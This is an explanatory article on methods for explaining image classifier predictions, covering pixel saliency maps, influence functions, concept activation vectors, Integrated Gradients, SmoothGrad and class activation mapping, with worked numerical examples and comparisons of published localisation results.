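# Explaining predictions by pixels and by training examples, and the case for concepts

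## What are pixel, training-example and concept explanations?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for it, such as "zebra". The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of arithmetic operations. These operations use millions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using labelled photographs. Nobody can tell why the network returned a particular label by reading those numbers, so researchers have built methods that explain a prediction after the network has made it. Many of these methods give each part of the input, or each training example, an *attribution*, which is a number for how much it contributed to the prediction.

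Suppose a network labels a photograph "zebra" and someone asks why. One answer is the pixels the output is most sensitive to, which lie along the animal's flank. Another is the training photographs whose absence would have made the network less confident. A third is a human concept, "striped". All three answers can be true of the same prediction, because each concerns how the prediction would respond to a different change.

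The founding papers appeared between 2013 and 2017. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced saliency maps, which mark the pixels in an individual photograph that a network's output is sensitive to. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015; conference version 2016) mapped the image regions that contribute to a label. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) applied influence functions, which statisticians had developed in the 1970s and 1980s, to neural networks. Later that year, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used concepts to explain predictions in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Their main example was the concept of stripes in the prediction of "zebra".

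### The counterfactual behind each answer

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that people who ask "why did this happen?" usually mean "why this instead of that?" Each kind of explanation supplies its own alternative, or counterfactual.

The counterfactual for pixels is a change to a single pixel. In an example from Mucsányi and colleagues, a pixel in a photograph of a cat has red, green and blue values of 232, 216 and 231. Raising the red value to 233, with everything else unchanged, lowers the network's score for "cat" from 96.5% to 96.4%. Repeating this for every pixel would rank them all, but would take more than 50,000 runs of the network for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. For tiny changes, calculus gives the same information for all pixels in a single calculation.

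Larger changes are possible too, but what they test depends on the replacement. Covering a patch of the cat with grey tests how the prediction changes when the patch is missing. Pasting part of a dog over it tests which features favour a cat over a dog.

For training examples, the counterfactual is that a particular example was absent from training. The direct way to measure its effect is to delete it, retrain the network on the rest and compare the two networks, which is called *leave-one-out retraining*. Simonyan and colleagues studied a network trained on 1.2 million photographs, so testing every photograph this way would have taken 1.2 million more training runs. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The photographs they pick out need not resemble the one under study. In a network that Koh and Liang trained to tell dogs from fish, some of the training images that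 most helped it recognise a particular fish were pictures of dogs.

The concept question, "what if the image were more striped?", is harder to pose, because no single pixel is striped. Kim and colleagues let the user define the concept by collecting pictures of it; in one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept were enough. They then find a direction inside the network that separates those pictures from random ones, and calculate how the zebra score would change if the network's internal state moved slightly in that direction, without altering the photograph. The user also has to choose the concept beforehand, whereas the pixels and training photographs to consider are already given.

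### Terms that the formulas use

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) starts with a classifier small enough to write out in full. Its input is a greyscale image of two by two pixels, and it chooses between "cat", "chicken" and "dog". For each class, it multiplies each pixel value by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. The twelve weights and three constants are the classifier's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. A deep network has many layers of such sums, with simple non-linear steps in between, but it also ends with one raw number per class, called the *class score* or logit.

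Class scores can be negative or very large, so a function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the two lower scores each drop by one, the leading class rises to 84% although its own score has not moved. For this reason Simonyan and colleagues worked with class scores: a change that raises the probability of "zebra" may only have made "horse" less likely.

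The *loss* measures how wrong the network is on one example. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, which is 0.41 when that probability is 67% and 0.17 when it is 84%. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training set as small as possible. Results from influence functions are usually given as the change in loss on a test photograph.

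A *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each variable. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that variable changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the two-by-two classifier, the gradient of the "cat" score with respect to the pixels is the four cat weights, whatever the image. In a deep network, the slopes differ from one photograph to the next, and those computed for a photograph hold only for small changes to that photograph. Computing a network's gradient takes little computation, because backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, finds all the slopes in one pass forward through the layers and one pass back.

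The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives, the slopes of the slopes, and here it describes how sharply the training loss curves as the parameters change. Training leaves the parameters near a low point of the loss, and influence functions use the Hessian to estimate how far removing an example moves that point. With a single parameter, the loss near its minimum looks like a bowl. If removing an example tilts the bowl by a slope $g$, and the bowl has curvature $h$, the low point moves by about $g/h$. The same tilt therefore moves it a hundred times further in a shallow bowl with curvature 0.1 than in a steep one with curvature 10. With many parameters, the Hessian has a row and a column for each, so it has about 61 million entries for a digit classifier of 7,840 parameters that Koh and Liang used. *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (2019) notes that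 the gradient and Hessian both vary with the parameters, and so change during training. Values computed for one trained network therefore apply only to that network.

A convolutional layer in the network slides small filters across its input, and the outputs of each filter form a grid called a *feature map*. Zhou and colleagues treat each feature map as showing where some visual pattern appears. For example, one map might have high values wherever dark and light bands alternate. Each cell depends only on a limited patch of the photograph, called its receptive field, so the grid roughly preserves location.

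A layer's *activations* are the numbers it outputs for a given photograph. In two of the networks that Zhou and colleagues modified, the last convolutional layer outputs 1,024 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. Listed in one row, these values form a vector of 200,704 numbers, so each photograph corresponds to a point in a space with 200,704 dimensions. We can then describe a direction in which the points for striped things lie, and the concept method takes its derivative along such a direction.

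### Differentiating a finished network

Mucsányi and colleagues write a prediction as

$$Y = \text{Model}(X;\, \theta(X^{\text{tr}}))$$

Here $X$ is the photograph, $\theta$ is the parameters, and $X^{\text{tr}}$ is the training set, on which the parameters depend. A prediction can be explained through either $X$ or $X^{\text{tr}}$. Saliency methods hold $\theta$ fixed and differentiate the class score with respect to $X$. Influence functions hold $X$ fixed, differentiate the loss with respect to $\theta$, and use the Hessian to work out how $\theta$ would have changed if the training set had been different.

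Pixel and training-example explanations both take the trained model as given. Koh and Liang contrast their approach with explanations of a fixed model because they ask where the model came from. Their question does differ in this way, but their calculation still starts from the finished parameters and never trains a second network.

| Explanation | "Zebra" because of | Counterfactual | Differentiates with respect to |
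|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | these pixels | What if this pixel changed? | the input image |
| Training example | these training photographs | What if this example had been absent from training? | the parameters |
| Concept | "striped" | What if the image were more striped? | a layer's activations, along the concept's direction |

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that attribution to inputs and attribution to training data differ mainly in what they are applied to, and much less in technique. Each has a brute-force version, covering part of the image or retraining without an example, and a faster version that uses gradients. If they are right, the faster versions also share a weakness, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while the person asking about the zebra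 often wants to know the effect of a large one, such as removing a whole photograph from the training data or covering the zebra's whole flank.

### Local and global explanations

A *local* explanation explains one prediction, and a *global* one explains a whole class or model. Saliency maps are local. Kim and colleagues imagine two photographs of cats whose maps differ in how brightly the ears show up. Neither map shows how much ears matter to the label "cat" in general, so a person who wants to know has to look through photographs one at a time and form an impression. Influence scores are even more local, because each links one training example to one test example.

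Concept explanations can be local or global. A local explanation measures how the zebra score for one photograph responds to the concept "striped". The *TCAV score* (testing with concept activation vectors) is global. It is the fraction of a class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved towards the concept. A TCAV score of 0.9 for "striped" would mean that the zebra score would rise for nine in ten zebra photographs.

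A short weighted sum can closely match a deep network around one photograph, but according to Mucsányi and colleagues, no such sum can faithfully represent the whole network on every input. The TCAV score is a more limited kind of global explanation. It counts the results of testing one narrow property of the network on many photographs, and doesn't describe the rest of the network.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

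An explanation can be convincing but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that earlier work had often conflated. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction.

Suppose the zebra score depended mostly on dry grass in the background, because most zebra photographs in the training set had it. A faithful map would then highlight the grass, even though this would look like a malfunction. Almost everyone would think a map that highlighted the animal looked right, but it would be unfaithful.

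Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning may be the worst outcome here.

They also warn against measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help people. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. Asking people to rate explanations fails for a similar reason, since anyone who knew how the model worked well enough to judge an explanation would not need it.

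Even a correct calculation does not guarantee faithfulness in this sense. Mucsányi and colleagues stress that a gradient gives the true effect of a tiny change to one pixel at a time, but that this does not make it a true list of the prediction's causes. Pixels act together, and the network may respond quite differently to larger changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information because it is simpler than the model, and they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

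There is still no settled way to measure that degree. Nobody can observe a network's reasons directly, so researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that vary between tasks and models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) spells out the minimum requirement that a check must be able to refute the explanation. If a method gives the same output after the network's weights are randomised, that output cannot explain what the weights do.

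Training-example explanations are easier to check than pixel or concept explanations, at least for small models, because a researcher can delete a training example, retrain the model and compare the estimated effect with the actual one. For pixels and concepts, no comparable measurement of the correct attribution exists outside datasets built for the purpose.

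## How does a gradient show which pixels a class score depends on?

For one kind of classifier, the importance of each pixel is easy to state. A linear classifier, such as the two-by-two one described earlier, computes the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ as

$$S_c(I) = w_c^{\top} I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image written as one long list of pixel values, $w_c$ holds the class's weights, and $b_c$ is the class's constant. Each weight is the slope of the score with respect to its pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues took the size of the weight as the pixel's importance. In a deep network the score is not a weighted sum of pixels, so they looked for something to use in place of the weights.

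### The saliency map

A smooth curve looks almost straight close up, and the same holds for a network's class score. The *first-order Taylor expansion* replaces the score near a particular photograph $I_0$ with a linear function that has the same value and the same slopes there:

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^{\top}(I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The gradient $w$ takes the place of the weights. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative moves the score noticeably, and Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object.

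A colour photograph has three values per pixel, and so three derivatives. The saliency map ignores their signs and keeps the largest:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| w_{ijk} \right|$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's row and column and $k$ runs over red, green and blue. A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets a saliency of 0.7. The map therefore shows that the pixel matters to the score, but not whether brightening it would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give a possible reason why ignoring the sign produces clearer pictures for ordinary photographs. A dark ball on a bright background has negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, although both are equally good evidence for "ball". For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the sign is informative.

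One backward pass produces the whole map because every derivative is of the same number, the class score. Backpropagation starts at that score and works down through the layers. At each layer, it combines the derivatives from the layer above with the layer's own to get the derivative of the score with respect to that layer's inputs. The next layer down reuses these results, so backpropagation does the calculation for the upper layers once rather than once per pixel. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the pass produces 150,528 derivatives, one for each of the three colour values in each pixel.

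### Class score or probability?

Simonyan and colleagues explained their preference for the raw class score in connection with a different kind of picture, the *class-model image*. To make one, they started from an image of zeros and adjusted its pixels step by step to increase

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

The second term keeps the pixel values small. The result is an artificial image that combines several aspects of how a class looks, and it does not explain any particular photograph. They also tried maximising the class's probability, which can rise merely because other classes' scores fall, but the images were less distinct.

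The same choice affects saliency maps. Differentiating the softmax function gives

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x} \right)$$

where $x$ is one pixel value. A pixel that raises every class score equally gets zero, which seems right, since it does nothing to favour one class. But the derivatives also shrink as the network becomes more confident. If $P_c$ is 0.999, the other probabilities add up to 0.001, and the map is about a thousand times fainter than the differences between the class scores would suggest. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally recommend the probability, but make an exception for methods that suffer from such vanishing gradients.

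A more serious objection to the raw score is that two networks with identical predictions on every image can have completely different saliency maps, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same function $g(I)$ to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. However, the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be any pattern.

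Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that ordinary networks produce recognisable maps because their class scores also carry information about what images of each class typically look like, which a classifier does not strictly need. When they trained networks to strengthen this implicit model of images, the gradients became more structured and explained predictions better. Weakening it had the opposite effect. Some of the structure in a map may therefore come from what the network has learned about images in general, and not from what distinguishes a zebra from a horse.

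*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient methods locate the relevant region better with raw class scores than with probabilities, while methods based on class activation maps tend to do better with probabilities. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice between scores and probabilities as still under debate.

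### Finding objects with the map

To test whether salient pixels lie on the object, Simonyan and colleagues entered the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013, a large image-recognition competition. Entrants had to name an object and draw a box around it. Their network had trained only on labels, without any information about where the objects were.

The most salient pixels may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so Simonyan and colleagues used the map as a starting point for segmentation by colour. They took examples of the object's colours from the top 5% of pixels by saliency, and examples of the background's colours from the bottom 30%. The GraphCut algorithm then used these two colour models to divide the whole image into foreground and background. They treated the largest connected piece of foreground as the object and the box around it as its predicted location. They repeated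 this for each of the network's five highest-scoring classes.

The top-5 error, the share of test images for which none of the five answers was correct, was 46.4%. The winning entry, which was trained on examples of object locations, had an error of 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues' entry from the year before, which used a fully supervised method on the same dataset, had an error of 50.0%.

This is good evidence that large derivatives tend to fall on the object, although the result is partly due to the colour segmentation. It is weaker evidence that the maps describe the network correctly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that an object's surroundings, such as the leaf a cabbage butterfly sits on, may also contribute to a prediction. If the network did use the leaf, a map that correctly marked it would do worse in a test based on boxes.

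### Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) had already presented another way to trace a network's activations back to pixels. Its *deconvolutional network* keeps one activation in a chosen layer, sets the others in that layer to zero, and runs the network's operations in reverse.

The deconvolutional network reverses a convolution by applying the same filters flipped horizontally and vertically. Max pooling can't be fully reversed, because it keeps only the largest value in each small region. The deconvolutional network therefore records where each maximum was, in variables called switches, and puts the value back there. For the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero, it applies another ReLU to the signal on the way down.

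Simonyan and colleagues compared these steps with backpropagation and found that the two procedures differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation lets the signal through if the ReLU's input was positive when the network processed the photograph. The deconvolutional network ignores that input and lets the signal through if the signal itself is positive. Backpropagation is more general than the deconvolutional network because it can start from any unit, including a class score.

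The next variant combined the two rules. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had built a network without max pooling, so there were no switches to record. For its higher layers, the deconvolutional network failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure. Their remedy, *guided backpropagation*, lets the signal through only if both the ReLU's input and the signal are positive:

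$$R_n = R_{n+1} \cdot \mathbf{1}(X_n > 0) \cdot \mathbf{1}(R_{n+1} > 0)$$

Here $X_n$ is the ReLU's input, $R_{n+1}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, $R_n$ is the signal passed down, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if its condition holds and zero otherwise. Three ReLUs with made-up values show the difference:

| | ReLU A | ReLU B | ReLU C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input when processing the photograph | 2 | −1 | 3 |
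| Signal arriving from above | 4 | 5 | −6 |
| Passed on by backpropagation | 4 | 0 | −6 |
| Passed on by a deconvolutional network | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation gives much cleaner pictures, but Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that it does not compute a true gradient. At ReLU C it discards the −6, and with it the evidence that the unit lowers the score. Smilkov and colleagues found that it produced the sharpest pictures of the methods they compared, but was the weakest at separating two objects in the same photograph. It later did badly in tests that randomise a network's weights.

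### When the gradient is zero

A true gradient can mislead as well. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and stops responding once their sum reaches one:

$$S = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

The inputs might stand for two patches of stripes, either of which is enough to give "zebra" its full score. When the inputs are (0.2, 0.3), the score is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 1), because a small increase in either input raises the score by the same amount. When the inputs are (1, 1), the score is 1 and the gradient is (0, 0). In this situation, known as *saturation*, a saliency map would be blank even though the score would be zero without the two inputs.

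Covering the inputs one at a time does not solve the problem. If $x_1$ is set to zero, $x_2$ still keeps the score at 1, and vice versa, so each input looks unimportant.

Saturation affects real classifiers too. Sundararajan and colleagues blame it for a gradient map that highlighted irrelevant parts of a fireboat photograph.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient at (1, 1) still correctly measures *sensitivity*, which is how much the score would change if an input changed slightly. But people who look at a saliency map often want to know each pixel's *contribution*, which is its share of the score the network gave.

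*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference with two investments. Suppose capital after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, and someone has put \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But the first investment contributed \$105,000 of the final capital and the second only \$10,000. Sensitivity and contribution therefore rank the investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of attribution "local" and the second "global", although both concern a single prediction.

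A contribution always depends on a comparison. In the investment example, the comparison is with having invested nothing. For images, the input that stands for "nothing" is usually called the *baseline*, and the researcher has to choose it.

*Gradient times input* was an early attempt to measure contribution:

$$A_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear classifier, the gradient for pixel $i$ multiplied by the pixel's value is exactly the term that the pixel adds to the score. In a deep network, this product estimates how much the score would fall if the pixel's value went to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) recommended the multiplication in *Not Just a Black Box* because it made saliency maps considerably clearer. They also showed that in ReLU networks it gives essentially the same result as layer-wise relevance propagation,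 which divides the score among the units of each layer in turn, from the output back to the pixels.

Some of that clarity may come from the photograph rather than the network. Smilkov and colleagues observe that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the final map even if the gradient has none. They also describe a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is zero, the ball's pixels all get an attribution of zero, however much the network depends on them.

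The result of multiplying gradient by input also depends on how the image is encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers that make the same predictions on the same images, but one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other takes values from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients are identical, but gradient times input gives different maps. The method also doesn't solve saturation, because at (1, 1) it multiplies each input by a slope of zero.

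### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed *Integrated Gradients* to handle saturation. Their method does not rely on the slope at the photograph alone. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, changes it gradually into the photograph $x$, and averages the slopes along the way:

$$A_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

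$F$ is the network's output for the class (Sundararajan and colleagues used the probability), and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the photograph.

In the saturation example, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Both slopes are 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, where the inputs add up to 1, and both are 0 after that. The average slope for each input is therefore 0.5. Since each input changes by 1, each gets an attribution of 0.5.

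The two attributions add up to 1, the difference between the score at (1, 1) and the score at (0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness*, and it holds for any network whose gradient exists almost everywhere. It also provides a check on the calculation, because a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. The researchers found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total to within 5% of the correct value.

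Integrated Gradients also avoids sudden jumps in the credit it assigns. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit whose output is zero until its input reaches 10, then rises one for one with the input. At an input of 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but gradient times input credits the input with 10.01. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero credits it with 0.01.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that infinitely many sets of attributions satisfy completeness, because a single prediction gives one equation, for the total, and as many unknowns as there are features. Sundararajan and colleagues narrow the choice with further requirements. For example, two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions, and two features with interchangeable roles and equal values should get equal attributions.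 Among methods that average slopes along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats such features equally.

Other reasonable methods can still divide the credit differently from Integrated Gradients. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and inputs of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller input along the whole path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which economists developed for sharing costs, switches the inputs from their baseline values one at a time, averages over every order, and gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective. A later impossibility theorem limits what anyone can infer from such shares, even when they add up correctly.

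The baseline matters just as much. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and gives a score near zero, such as a black image or pure noise. With a black baseline, $x_i - x_i'$ is zero for every black pixel, so Integrated Gradients cannot highlight the black ball either.

### SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps are also speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the image for no obvious reason. Smilkov and colleagues proposed that this happens because the gradient varies sharply with tiny changes to the image. They gradually changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see and tracked the gradient at one pixel. It fluctuated strongly, although the network labelled every version correctly.

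*SmoothGrad* averages out these fluctuations by adding random noise to several copies of the photograph and taking the mean of their maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(I) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(I + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when $\sigma$ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 photographs, they judged these maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients.

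They made these judgements by eye because they had no correct maps to compare with. They also acknowledged that the speckles might be faithful, since scattered pixels could be central to the network's decision. If so, smoothing would make the map more plausible but less accurate.

*AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that adding noise pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, for example making them darker than black, and that these invalid images add their own noise to the map. The paper puts the share of this noise at up to 12.62%.

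The table shows each method's result for the two points in the saturation example, with a baseline of (0, 0) and, for SmoothGrad, 10% noise.

| Method | Attribution to input $i$ | Problem it was designed to solve | At (0.2, 0.3) | At (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $\partial S / \partial x_i$ | | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | gradient with negative signals removed at each ReLU | unclear pictures in networks without max pooling | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
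| Gradient times input | $x_i \, \partial S / \partial x_i$ | unclear gradient maps | (0.2, 0.3) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | $(x_i - x_i') \times$ average slope from baseline to input | saturation | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| SmoothGrad | average gradient over noisy copies | speckled maps | about (1, 1) | about (0, 0) |

Guided backpropagation gives zeros even at (0.2, 0.3), because a network can compute this score as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. The minus sign in front of the ReLU makes the signal arriving there negative, so guided backpropagation discards it. SmoothGrad does not help at (1, 1), because noise of this size almost never brings the sum of the inputs below one.

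### Why one number per pixel is not enough

Ancona and colleagues prove that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods they compare can give each pixel a number that correctly predicts the effect of removing it, both alone and together with others. They define a property called *Sensitivity-n*, which a method has if, for every group of $n$ inputs, the attributions add up to the fall in the score when all the inputs in the group are set to zero.

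The saturation example shows why the property cannot hold for every $n$. At (1, 1), removing either input alone leaves the score unchanged, so both attributions would have to be 0. But removing both inputs lowers the score by 1, so the attributions would also have to add up to 1. Removing one input at a time satisfies the property for $n = 1$, while Integrated Gradients satisfies it when $n$ is the total number of inputs.

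Ancona and colleagues also measured how well each method predicts the effect of removing intermediate-sized groups of inputs. For each size, they chose 100 random groups and averaged the results over about a thousand examples from each dataset. Removing one input at a time worked best for very small groups but became less accurate as the groups grew. They recommend Integrated Gradients and similar methods for effects that involve many pixels at once. On Inception V3, a large classifier of ordinary photographs, all the gradient methods were poor at predicting even whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

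## How does class activation mapping find the regions behind a class score?

Zhou and colleagues changed the last layers of a deep network so that its class score, though not a sum over pixels, is a sum over regions of the photograph. Their *class activation map* (CAM) shows each region's contribution to the score.

### Exchanging two sums

AlexNet and VGGnet, two widely used classifiers of the time, ended in several fully connected layers. Every output of such a layer depends on every input, so these layers mix information from all parts of the photograph. Zhou and colleagues replaced them with *global average pooling* and a single linear layer. The pooling step averages the cells of each feature map from the last convolutional layer, and the linear layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of those averages.

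Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and let $w_k^c$ be the weight that connects this map to class $c$. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum instead of an average, which only changes the scale. They also set the class's constant to zero, because it made almost no difference to accuracy. The class score is then

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

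Addition gives the same total in any order, so the two sums can change places:

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

$M_c$ is the class activation map. The network adds up each feature map and then combines the totals, whereas CAM combines the feature maps cell by cell and leaves the cells separate. The cells of $M_c$ therefore add up exactly to the class score, which gives CAM the completeness property of Integrated Gradients, with grid cells in place of pixels.

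Suppose a network has only two feature maps, one for stripes and one for grass, and a photograph produces these values:

$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each map sums to 4. If the class "zebra" has weights of 1 and −0.5, its score is 4 − 2 = 2. If "meadow" has weights of 0.25 and 1, its score is 1 + 4 = 5. The class activation maps are

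$$M_{\text{zebra}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{meadow}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and their cells add up to 2 and 5. The same feature maps thus give a different picture for each class. The negative cells are evidence against "zebra". Some later descriptions of CAM, including the review by Wang and colleagues, apply a ReLU to the map, which would turn both −1s into zeros and leave a total of 4 instead of 2.

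Subtracting one map from the other shows why the network preferred "meadow". The difference is −3 in the top left and 3 in each of the bottom cells, which adds up to the 3-point gap between the scores. This comparison also avoids Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to raw class scores, because anything added equally to every class cancels out. A recent method, Finer-CAM, explains why a class scored higher than a similar one, according to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 class activation mapping methods.

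### Finding objects without box labels

Zhou and colleagues rebuilt AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet in this way and trained them further on 1.3 million labelled photographs. They then tested the maps on the ILSVRC localisation task, which Simonyan and colleagues had entered with their gradient maps. They kept the cells with values above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected group. The table gives the results on the test set.

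| Method | Box labels in training | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | no | 46.4% |
| CAM on GoogLeNet, one box per class | no | 42.9% |
| CAM on GoogLeNet, boxes chosen by a rule of thumb | no | 37.1% |
| AlexNet | yes | 34.2% |
| GoogLeNet | yes | 26.7% |

The best-known figure, 37.1%, depends on how Zhou and colleagues used the five permitted answers. They submitted a tight and a loose box for each of the two highest-scoring classes, and one loose box for the third. With one box per class, class activation mapping's advantage over the gradient map was 3.5 points.

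That comparison also involves different networks. On the validation set, Zhou and colleagues found an error of 50.6% for gradient maps on the original GoogLeNet and 43.0% for CAM on the rebuilt version. For AlexNet, the errors were almost equal, at 52.6% for gradient maps and 52.2% for CAM. Adding two convolutional layers lowered CAM's error to 49.5%.

The new ending made the networks slightly less accurate. Zhou and colleagues report a loss of 1 to 2 points in most cases, which roughly matches the rise in top-5 error of 0.8 points for VGGnet and 1.9 for GoogLeNet. Their top-1 errors, which count only the first answer, rose by 2.2 and 3.1 points. AlexNet's top-1 error rose by 8.5 points, or 2.3 with the two additional layers. When a network is rebuilt to use CAM, the method explains the rebuilt network, which may not make its predictions in the same way as the original.

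Pooling also affects what the network learns. Suppose one feature map has a value of 4 in a single cell and another has a value of 4 in all four cells. Max pooling gives 4 for both, so training does not favour the second. Sum pooling gives 4 and 16, which rewards the network for responding to every distinctive part of an object. When Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet with max pooling and with average pooling, the two versions classified about equally well, but their localisation errors were 45.3% and 43.0% respectively.

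In a dataset of 200 bird species, the area shared by the map's box and the true box was at least half the area they covered together in 41.0% of images, compared with 5.5% by chance. Training and testing a classifier on the contents of the map's boxes raised its accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%. Using boxes drawn by people raised it to 70.5%, so the regions CAM picked out contained much of what distinguishes one species from another.

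### How coarse the map is

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the rebuilt VGGnet produces a map of 14 by 14 cells, with one value for each block of 16 by 16 pixels, or 196 in all. Software enlarges the map to the size of the photograph and smooths it, which makes it look more detailed than it is. CAM can show that a region containing a zebra's head contributed to the score, but not which pixels in that region mattered.

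Zhou and colleagues removed some of GoogLeNet's convolutional layers to get a grid of this size, because the original's last feature maps have only 7 by 7 cells.

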